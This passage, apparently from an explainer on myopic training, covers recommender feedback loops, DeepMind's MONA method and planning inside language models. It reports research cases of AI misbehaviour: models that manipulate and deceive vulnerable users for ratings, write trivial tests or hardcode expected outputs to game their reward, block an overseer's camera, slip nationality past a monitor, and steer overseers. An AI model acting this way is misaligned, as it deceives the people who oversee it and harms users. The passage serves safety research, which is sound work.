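| Population-based training | Often cooperates, with large populations and short intervals | Close to REINFORCE alone, with some exceptions |
| REINFORCE with a REINFORCE outer loop | Cooperates only if T is above 1 | Swapping remains effective |
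| Q-learning, favourable start | 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperate | No agent mostly cooperates |

The exceptions occurred with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents cooperated up to 20% of the time despite the swapping.

The remedy restores the condition that Demski's argument relied on, that other parts of the system share the benefits of a manipulation. A commenter on *Partial Agency* suggested that evolutionary algorithms would tend to produce far-sighted models, but later withdrew the argument. If a population learns from one stream of data, a member that makes the data easier to predict gains no advantage over the others, just as in Solomonoff induction. Population-based training is different when each learner has its own environment, because each learner then keeps the benefits of its earlier behaviour.

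Companies can create the same selection pressure without population-based training. Suppose a news site tests three versions of its recommender on separate groups of readers and keeps whichever is most accurate after a month. A version that drove away its unpredictable readers in the first week would have an advantage, even if the developers trained all three with a gamma of 0. Reassigning readers to versions at random each day would remove most of that advantage, because all three versions would then share the remaining readers.

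### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training on a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in the top article, and their interest in that type of article always grows a little. The recommender is a small neural network trained by gradient descent to predict clicks, and population-based training selects among 20 copies of it every ten steps.

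They ran 20 trials with selection and 20 without. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the readership and the readers' interests changed faster. Interests also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

Some shift was inevitable, because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that every recommendation affects the readers. A more accurate recommender might also cause more shift just by showing people what they like, so they compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused more shift than the others, but at low accuracy they caused less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders could respond to the incentive.

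This evidence is weaker than that from the unit tests, where the learner has to accept a worse score now to change its future data. On the simulated site, one recommendation can be the best choice now and also change the readers, so a large shift doesn't by itself reveal an incentive. The result also required the types of reader to be about equally common at the start and the readership to change faster than individual interests.

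Context swapping did not work here. It had no clear effect on the amount of shift when the recommenders used selection, and it mainly slowed learning when they did not use it. The copies of the site start with the same readers but develop differently, so a recommender that has adapted to one copy may do badly on the next. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the best immediate action is the same in every copy.

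### Leaving people alone or keeping them the same

In a footnote, Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. If the news site penalized its recommender for every change in readers' interests, the recommender would have a reason to withhold an article that might persuade someone, whereas an indifferent recommender would not.

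But indifference does not prevent influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) contains an example that helps to show this. An AI system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original outlook. Bob originally rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, but he rates it at +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues find that for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step.

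A system that counts only the current rating would leave the original Bob as he is. But if Bob already believed the theories, it would keep showing them to him because each one earns +100 immediately. This would keep him a conspiracy theorist, even though the system has no incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues call the length of the horizon a "useful—but imperfect" means of controlling influence, and note that shortening it can create other incentives to influence people.

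Using a person's original preferences as a permanent standard has its own dangers. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers train it on what a client approves of at the start. If the client initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

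### Recommenders and language models since 2020

The learners in the 2020 tests were tiny, but later work has found systems changing their own data on a much larger scale. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that showed people sleep reminders to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo's explanation is that the campaign revealed strong demand for the promoted content, and that the recommender learned from the resulting data and changed what it showed people. On this account, the recommender responded to the new data but did not cause the campaign to get it.

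Language models learn from people whose opinions earlier models may have influenced. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examined messages people sent to GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out. In some cases diversity also increased over time, and they suggest this may be because people found more uses for the models.

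Their mathematical model shows how beliefs can get stuck even when the AI has no incentive to manipulate anyone. One AI adviser learns from N − 1 people and reports a combined opinion back to them. The people treat that opinion as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. If the AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, the group fails to converge on the truth whenever (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1. The AI in this model only averages opinions, so giving it a short-sighted objective would change nothing.

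Outside events also change what people read, ask and believe, so it is hard to measure how much a deployed system has shifted its own data. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) extend the theory of performative prediction to cover both sources of change at once, and work out when repeated retraining can keep up with them.

Some developers want their systems to influence users' later behaviour. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes methods for audio streaming that favour recommendations likely to form lasting listening habits. It takes 60 days to find out whether listeners stick with a new podcast, so the methods predict the result from earlier signs. The paper contrasts this with the common industry practice of showing users whatever is most likely to get brief engagement. The incentive to change users' future behaviour is part of the methods' stated objective, and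 hiding it from the learner would defeat that objective.

Removing the incentive to change future inputs would still leave incentives to manipulate people for immediate reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A model indifferent to who its next user will be could still learn this behavior, because the manipulation is rewarded in the current conversation.

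*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) varied how much the training signal depended on future outcomes. It trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tasks that require a series of decisions, and compared their choices with those of several known algorithms. Models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like Bayesian dynamic programming, which plans ahead over the whole task. All the tested models that received one-step rewards with γ at 0 behaved more like some other algorithm. When γ was raised and the rest of the reward stayed fixed, the closest match changed between 0.5 and 0.7. Training with γ at 0 did make these models' decisions more short-sighted, but the experiment had no outer selection loop like the one that undid this effect in 2020.

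## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Many useful actions earn no immediate reward, so a model trained with γ = 0 may never learn to do long tasks well. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a Google DeepMind training method, addresses this by having an overseer judge at each step how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The agent receives an immediate reward based on that judgement and no reward for what happens later.

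Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed the method to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Developers usually respond to a hack by changing the reward, but they can do that only for hacks they notice. Farquhar and colleagues expect advanced systems to find strategies that people cannot evaluate.

### Three objectives

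Let sᵢ be the situation, or *state*, in which the agent takes its i-th action. If π is the policy, then π(sᵢ) is the action it chooses there, and r(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) is the reward for that action. Ordinary training looks for the policy that maximizes

r(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, π(sᵢ₊₁)) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, π(sᵢ₊₂)) + …]

where the sum in brackets stops at the last step, T, and E is the average over the ways the episode might go. One-step training drops everything in the brackets and maximizes

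r(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))

This amounts to setting γ to 0, as for an absolutely myopic agent, except that here it describes what training rewards and not what the agent wants. MONA's objective has two parts:

rᴵ(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + rᴬ(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. In practice a single score may cover both.

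The change to an ordinary training program is small. After the agent has acted for a whole episode, the program splits the record into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward, and updates the policy as usual. Because each step is now its own episode, a reward at step 5 can no longer reinforce the action at step 1.

In a post about *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly relies on "foresight-via-optimization", in which later rewards reinforce the actions that led to them, even if no one understands why they worked. MONA relies on "foresight-via-reward", in which an action gets credit only if the overseer could see why it was worthwhile.

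### What counts as a step

In *MONA*, a step ends when the agent receives a reward, or when the environment responds in a way that the agent could take into account in its next action. A language model's reply is therefore a single step, even if it contains ten tests.

A *single-step* reward hack is one undesired action that gets a high reward, such as a chatbot's flattering but false answer. A *multi-step* hack needs at least two steps that earn a high return together but not separately. MONA removes the incentive only for multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, because a single step gives the agent fewer options and less chance to reach situations that people have never seen.

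That argument depends on keeping the steps small enough to judge. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, David Lindner, one of the developers, said he would use the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from. For a research agent, that might mean assessing its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. He also considers the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings close to MONA already, since it typically optimizes one response at a time.

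Demski worries that a capable system could do great damage within a short horizon, and the same worry applies to a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the step might have to be very short for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how short.

### Which incentives the training removes

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what a MONA agent has an incentive to influence. The theorem uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from the agent's action to the states it affects, and from those states to the rewards. An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if it could do better by controlling that variable directly. In a diagram with one decision, the agent can have this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a reward that the objective counts.

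In ordinary training, the action aᵢ affects every later state and, through those states, every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all of these states and rewards. MONA's objective includes only the immediate reward and the approval for step i. By the theorem, the agent then has a control incentive on sᵢ and on those two rewards, but not on the states from sᵢ₊₁ onward or the rewards from rᵢ₊₁ onward.

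The numbering of the states is confusing. In the three objectives, sᵢ is the state before the action, which the action cannot change. The proof in the appendix has an arrow from aᵢ to sᵢ, so there sᵢ is the state that the action produces. In the objectives' numbering that state is sᵢ₊₁, and the states that the agent has no incentive to control begin at sᵢ₊₂. The rewards keep their numbers. (The last line of the proof also has "j > M" where it must mean j > i.)

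A MONA agent can therefore have an incentive to shape the immediate result of its action, but not what follows from that result. That incentive would disappear if the overseer judged the action without seeing any result. In the discussion of the *MONA* post, however, one of the developers recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result, to avoid simple mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link.

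The agent still has an incentive to make a human overseer believe that an action will turn out well, whether or not it will, because the objective rewards the overseer's approval. But it has no incentive to do something at step 1 that will make the overseer easier to fool at step 5.

This result applies only to the objective used in each update. If developers trained several models with MONA and kept the one with the highest total reward, this selection could still favour multi-step hacks, just as selection among learners favoured cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

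### A model that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a two-step coding task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first turns a problem written in plain English into ten tests, each with an input and an expected output. It then writes a program, and its reward depends on how many of its own tests the program passes. The task simulates a future in which people rely on a system to help evaluate its own work.

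A fixed copy of the same model scores the tests. A test gets 1 point if its input is valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. Its instructions do not include judging whether the tests cover the problem well. The average score counts for a tenth as much as the reward for passing the tests, and the program loses 0.002 points for each character.

Both training methods used exactly the same rewards, with the test score serving as approval. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the program's reward. Suppose that varied tests score 1 and lead to a program that passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.9 and lead to a program that passes them all. Leaving out the length penalty, with γ at 1:

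| | Varied tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Reward for the program | 0.7 | 1 |
| Credit to the tests in ordinary training | 0.8 | 1.09 |
| Credit to the tests in MONA | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The real experiment used 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem had ten to twenty further tests that did not affect the reward. The model was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They ran each method with ten random seeds.

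Ordinary training produced a higher measured reward than MONA, but the resulting programs did worse on the hidden tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function, which takes eight more characters and so lowers the reward by 0.016 points.

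Filan asked why MONA had prevented the trivial tests, since a correct trivial test should score as well as a correct hard one. Lindner answered that the model wasn't inclined to write trivial tests at first and that MONA gave it no incentive to start. He also thought the scoring model probably gave somewhat higher scores to thorough tests, despite its instructions. The team had not tried scoring correctness alone.

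One-step training removed the incentive to write bad tests, but the model's initial habits or the scorer's bias must have kept the tests good. The experiment does not show what would happen if a model already tended to use the hack and the overseer could not tell the difference.

Under both methods, the model could still cheat within the second step. Sometimes it wrote a program that checked for each test input in turn and returned the expected answer. Only the length penalty that the designers had included kept this from increasing the model's reward.

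### Blocking the camera

To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a toy environment called Camera Dropbox. On a four-by-four grid, an agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole in the bottom left corner. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera pointed along the bottom row towards the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Otherwise the episode lasts 50 steps.

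The agent can cheat by pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing both into the hole unseen. If the intended route took 6 steps and the hack took 16, their returns would be 0.94 and 1.84.

In this environment, Farquhar and colleagues could calculate what a good overseer would approve of. They defined an ideal reward of +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box, found the best policy for it, and used the future reward that this policy would expect as the approval. They added random noise to imitate less reliable overseers, and varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count, from 1 to 50. A horizon of 1 is MONA. (The paper's general formula for an M-step horizon adds up M + 1 rewards, but the experiments count the current step as the first.)

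With a horizon of 1 and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even when the approval was very noisy, there was some horizon at which it performed strongly without hacking. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, though it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval.

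The agent might have avoided the hack only because it never found it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started a small neural network from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA replaced this policy with the intended one in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended one from scratch.

Farquhar and colleagues also built a version with four semi-transparent boxes, in which blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes, depending on the setup. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be without leading to the hack. A designer could use this only if they knew how elaborate the simplest hack was, and Farquhar and colleagues say that in practice nobody will know that.

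A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. In one small constructed decision problem, an agent with a one-step horizon earns 91 because the choice that looks best immediately is also the best overall. An agent with a two-step horizon takes the other path and earns −91.

### When approval depends on outcomes

In a third environment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them. Ordinary training taught the model to pass along the applicant's nationality without a monitor detecting it, while MONA did not. But the hack returned when Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model finish the task from each summary and used the resulting reward as the approval for that summary.

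Training was still one-step, so the agent had no incentive to coordinate with its own later decision. But it learned to write summaries whose tone steered the fixed model towards the decision with the higher reward. The summary now affected its approval through the simulated decision, so there was again a causal path through a later outcome.

A γ of 0 is therefore not enough. The approval must also not depend on the action's actual consequences, whether the overseer observes or simulates them. Otherwise a developer can measure a late outcome, record it as the reward for an early action, and truthfully say that the action gets no credit for later rewards. The tutoring chatbot that developers score by an exam a month later would fail this condition even if each conversation were a single step. So would any method that scores each step based on how the whole task ended.

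Between a pure forecast and a real outcome there are many intermediate cases. *MONA* lists six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge it |
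| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | Gives the same incentives as ordinary training |

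The main experiments used the second kind. The fixed model in the loan task played the part of the overseer in the fourth.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against the general approach in a 2020 post, *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. One of his objections is that it makes the supervisor's job harder. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the supervisor can give a reward of 0 and wait for the reply. If the reply is good, rewarding it also strengthens the decision to send the email. In myopic training, the supervisor has to judge immediately whether sending the email was a good idea.

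Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback but argue that superhuman performance is still possible. They prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after the agent's action, perfect one-step training produces an agent at least as good as the expert. Lindner makes the argument informally, saying that he often recognizes a good research proposal that he would not have thought of himself.

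They doubt that MONA could have produced the most famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood its strength only later. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this was a poor example because Lee and the commentators immediately took the move seriously. He suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement of positions and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur.

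Ngo also argued that far-sighted approval could restore the incentives that short-sighted training removes. To be useful, approval has to reflect an action's consequences. If the supervisor judges an action by imagining its outcome, the approval is an estimate of future reward, and the agent gains from any plan that the supervisor wrongly expects to end well. In Filan's retelling of Ngo's example, an AI system is writing a book. The supervisor reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realizing that the book will be propaganda for AI.

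A theorem in *MONA* makes this objection precise. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, one-step training produces an agent that is optimal for the original reward. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as evidence that short-sighted training can be competitive. But if the original reward has a flaw, the best policy exploits it, and so will the one-step agent. In Camera Dropbox, approval of this kind would have favoured blocking the camera. The experiment avoided this by basing approval on the ideal reward, which penalizes the second box.

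Lindner agreed with Filan that a multi-step hack can be optimal under MONA, but argued that training is unlikely to find it. The early steps of a hack usually look strange to someone thinking about the task, so they get less approval than ordinary steps, and no later reward makes up the difference.

Filan replied with an admittedly unrealistic story in which small steps are enough. An AI system that makes chemicals stumbles on a chemical that would make its supervisor slightly woozy and easier to please. The supervisor foresees giving a thumbs up in that state, takes this as a good sign and approves now. Each slightly stronger version then gets slightly more approval. Lindner could not rule the story out, but he pointed out that the future outcome was leaking into the approval.

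Their discussion narrowed this down to cases where the overseer foresees that an action will lead to a high reward but misses the trick behind it. An overseer who does not foresee the reward has no special reason to approve of the action, and one who foresees both the reward and the trick will disapprove. Lindner thinks one person imagining a plan is unlikely to foresee the reward but not the trick, but he agreed that a prediction market could do so.

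Imitation would avoid the problem because it is an output-only objective: the overseer scores an answer only by how closely it matches their own, without judging its consequences. MONA lacks this protection because it is designed to let the agent do better than the overseer.

### The policy that training produces

Ngo's remaining objection is that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. In the *MONA* post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah largely concede this. An agent might reason about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. MONA does not reward such reasoning, but training might favour an agent that reasons this way for other reasons. They consider this a reasonable concern but not an inevitable result. They add that a multi-step hack could arise by chance if each step happened to look best to the overseer.

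The experiments provide little evidence about such agents. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the team designed them so that ordinary training would produce easily visible hacks. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Under ordinary training, the agents tried various ways of colluding but went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA did, so there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent.

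The team published *MONA* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 and released code for Camera Dropbox, but its core members moved on to other work. Lindner told Filan that he most wanted to see the method tested in realistic settings, which he expected to be easier than when the project began because language-model agents had improved. He also suggested applying it to models that reason at length before answering, since training that rewards only the final answer might teach them to hide information in their written reasoning.

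One proposed extension would have a strong model advise a weaker, trusted one, and reward the strong model only when the weaker one approved its advice. In the discussion of the *MONA* post, a developer objected that if the weaker model also learned from how the task turned out, it would learn to approve whatever advice worked. Outcomes would then affect the strong model's reward through the weaker model's approval, even though the strong model's training was still one-step.

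## Next-token prediction: one model, several answers

MONA was designed to make training short-sighted. *Pretraining*, the first and longest stage in building a language model, is already short-sighted in one respect but far-sighted in another, so whether a model counts as myopic can depend on the definition.

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a pretraining text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is low if it assigned a high probability to the token that comes next. Training adds up the losses over all positions and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total.

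### What a prediction earns

The text exists before the model reads it. The token the model reads at position 6 is the one the author wrote, whatever the model predicted at position 5, so a prediction cannot make later tokens easier to predict.

*Steering Behaviour* (Murphy and Kinniment, 2022) gives an example of what a model would do if it could gain by making later text easier to predict. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training text. It is followed 9,999 times by an ordinary English sentence and once by a strange symbol and then a long string of the letter a. The string is very easy to predict, so a model optimized to make later predictions easier would predict the symbol after every "this". In pretraining, doing so would raise its loss in 9,999 cases without making the sentences that follow any easier to predict.

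Here, indifference to future inputs is a property of the training signal. janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, calls it "consequence-blindness" and says that confusing accurate text prediction with steering towards predictable text is one of the most common confusions in discussions of language models. The score is also output-only, as in the translation example.

The independence weakens when the training text includes the output of earlier models. Each update still treats the text as fixed, but the model may now be predicting text that depends on how models like it behave. As janus points out, it isn't clear what a model should output when predicting itself.

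### How later losses reach earlier positions

At each position, a transformer computes *hidden states*, lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer. Through *attention*, the computation at a later position can use the hidden states from earlier ones. The hidden states at position 5 help to predict token 6, but they may also help to predict token 20. During training, the gradient of the loss on token 20 flows back through attention, so gradient descent also adjusts the computation at position 5 to reduce that loss.

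In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) imagine that each position i has its own copy of the parameters, θᵢ. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the training update is a sum of terms, one for the effect of each θᵢ on each ℓⱼ with j at or after i. With three positions there are six terms. Three connect a position to its own loss, and the other three, the *off-diagonal* terms, connect a position to a later loss.

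In a comment on janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld separates the two kinds of influence with a toy model. One module turns an input x into an internal summary. A second module uses the summary to predict the x-th Fibonacci number, and a third uses the summary and the x-th number to predict the next one. For x = 10, the answers are 55 and 89. The third module may be too weak to work out 89 by itself, but it could add 55 to the previous Fibonacci number, 34.

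The second module could encode the 34 in its answer by outputting 55.0000000000034. Training doesn't encourage this, because the third module receives the true 55 instead of the second module's answer, and the extra decimals only make that answer less accurate. However, both losses send gradients into the summary. If the summary has too little room for everything, training can reduce accuracy on the first number to improve accuracy on the second.

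### Measuring the preparation

Researchers already knew that a model's hidden states contain information about tokens well beyond the next one. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help later, even though it is useless for the current prediction. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps the current prediction, and this happens to be useful later too.

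To tell these apart, they define a model that cannot pre-cache. Real transformers use the same parameters at every position, so the definition has to separate a parameter's effect on the current prediction from its effect on the preparation that came before. Parameters θ̃ are *myopic* if setting θ = θ̃ minimizes

ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ̃, θ) + ℓ₃(θ̃, θ̃, θ) + …

The last entry in each bracket is the parameters used at the current position, and the other entries are the parameters used at earlier positions. A myopic model therefore does as well as it can on the current prediction, averaged over positions, given the hidden states that the same parameters have already produced. As with performative stability, another model might still do better overall.

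The *myopia gap* is the lowest total loss of any myopic model minus the lowest total loss of any model. If the gap is near zero, a model can do almost as well using only features computed to predict the immediate next token (breadcrumbs).

To train a myopic model, Wu and colleagues let each position read the earlier hidden states but block gradients from flowing back through them. This stop-gradient removes the off-diagonal terms from the updates without limiting what the model can read. They prove that the procedure converges to a myopic model under conditions that include a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss. The losses of real networks don't meet this condition.

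The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number x and a switch. The right answer is usually x, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. A small network can compute this sum if it calculates one sine at each position and adds them up when needed, but the sine of the current x never helps with the current answer.

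| p | Loss with myopic training | Loss with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

These losses are divided by p, and a model that always outputs 0 would score 1.26. The myopic models did little or no better. The ordinary models learned to pre-cache even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines they computed were never used (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

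The gap was much smaller on ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter networks with the design of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12. A network that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where there was little earlier computation to draw on, and worse later.

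The gap could be small even if the ordinary model sacrificed a lot of accuracy at each position and gained slightly more at later ones. A second network, trained to make only the current prediction from the ordinary model's frozen hidden states, had a loss of 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. For a model of this size, preparing for later tokens therefore barely worsened its current predictions.

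Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, in tests on the Pythia family of open models at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from models that had already been pretrained in the ordinary way, so some of the difference may reflect how hard it is to undo what they had learned. janus reports informal experiments with models trained from scratch, between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, in which myopia also hurt performance more as scale increased, but gives no figures and warns against relying on the results.

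### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Those models are small by current standards, and their training texts were only 64 tokens long. Later work has looked for preparation inside larger models that companies had already trained. The best-known result is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces the computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku through *features*, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept.

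Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

The interventions are the stronger evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model tended to end the line on "habit" and changed the middle to fit. When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green", the model became likely to end on "green", though it doesn't rhyme. The same change at any other token had no effect. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the word whose feature they had added 70% of the time.

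They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had no plan in the other poems or their tools had failed to detect one. They also found their tracing method informative for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their case studies from the successes.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, checked the finding on 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them it worked only at the last word of the line, where it might simply have changed the sound the model had to match. The words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning.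 When the researchers deleted the first line and the final word of the second, the model still filled in the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had been leading up to it.

They found the same pattern in answers to questions. Pushing a model towards "heart" instead of "eye" at the question mark made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

How much planning researchers report depends on what they count as planning. Maar and colleagues call it universal from 1 billion parameters up, though weaker in small models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count it only when an internal representation both causes a later word and shapes the text before it. In Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, they found that models often pick out a rhyme early, but that even the large ones seldom plan far ahead. *Where's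 the Plan?* (2026) finds that where the planning information sits, and whether it moves to a particular site, depends on the model's size and design. Planning also seems limited in models that reason in writing before they answer. Xu et al. (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested whether hidden states early in the reasoning reveal what comes later, and concluded that precise planning is "myopic", meaning short-range.

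### What the plan is for

These experiments are evidence against myopic cognition, at least over a line of verse, because the model's choice of "like" depends on a word that comes several tokens later.

But they don't establish what the model's goal is. A poet who wrote "like a starving" probably had "rabbit" in mind, so a predictor has to guess the rhyme to predict the words before it. janus makes the same point about chess, where predicting a good player's next move means working out the replies to it. A system whose only goal was to get its next prediction right would plan in both cases.

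The word "rabbit" can do little to help predict "His", the first word of the line, so its presence at the line break looks like pre-caching. If so, losses on later tokens shaped the computation there, as the off-diagonal terms allow. But training could have shaped the network this way without giving it any goal that extends past the next token.

### The dispute over steering

Murphy and Kinniment wanted a test that would show more than this. They call a language model myopic if everything it has learned serves to reduce its loss on the next token alone, and non-myopic if it can trade a higher loss on the next token for a lower total loss over several tokens.

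In one experiment, researchers told models to choose at random between a toxic answer and a helpful one, labelled A and B. The letters are harmless, so a model that avoided the toxic answer's letter seemed to be looking ahead to what would follow. Over more than 1,000 prompts, OpenAI's original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference, while three of four fine-tuned InstructGPT models clearly favoured the helpful answer's letter.

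Murphy and Kinniment then realized that this did not settle the matter, because a model might have learned to avoid any letter next to toxic words in the prompt, without anticipating anything. They proposed comparing prompts that call for only the letter with prompts that call for the whole answer. If a model avoided the toxic option more strongly when choosing it meant writing it out, they would count this as non-myopic.

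Commenters on the post disagreed about what counts as myopia. One took it to mean that a model represents nothing beyond the next token, and argued that GPT-3 was plainly not myopic. After a description of an orange predator from India, GPT-3 preferred "a" to "an", apparently because it had inferred "tiger". Murphy replied that the inference was a means of predicting "a", so the model was still myopic in the sense that matters for safety.

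Another commenter imagined a prompt that described the AI in a dialogue as never saying anything offensive. A good next-token predictor would avoid the toxic option's letter, since choosing it would make the description less likely to be true. Murphy considered this consistent with myopia, but would see the same behaviour as a sign of non-myopia in a model trained on whole responses and given no such prompt. The commenter thought the label should be the same in both cases.

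Another objection to the definition is that the model has nothing to compromise on. The usual loss is a proper scoring rule, so on a fixed text, giving each next token its true probability minimizes both the total loss and the loss on each token. This is right for a model with unlimited capacity. When capacity is limited, the compromise is in how the model divides its computation between present and later tokens, as in Oesterheld's summary, and it needn't involve steering.

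Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks whether the model distorts its prediction for the sake of later text. A model that avoids an offensive reply because the dialogue is about a polite AI is predicting accurately. In the "this" example, a model that gave the strange symbol a probability well above 1 in 10,000 would be distorting its prediction toward easier text. Even then, poor training would be a simpler explanation unless the same bias appeared across many cases where the later text was easy.

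### When the model writes the text

Reinforcement learning on whole responses changes how tokens are rewarded. The model now writes the text itself, and each token it writes becomes input for the next. A grader scores the finished response, and training assigns that score to every token in it.

Suppose people answer a question with "Yes" 70% of the time and "Perhaps" 30% of the time. Pretraining teaches the model those proportions. If the grader gives responses that begin with "Yes" an average score of 0.4 and those that begin with "Perhaps" an average score of 0.6, reinforcement learning pushes the model towards "Perhaps" because of the text that follows it. If the grader gave predictable text higher scores, training would reward the model for steering towards such text.

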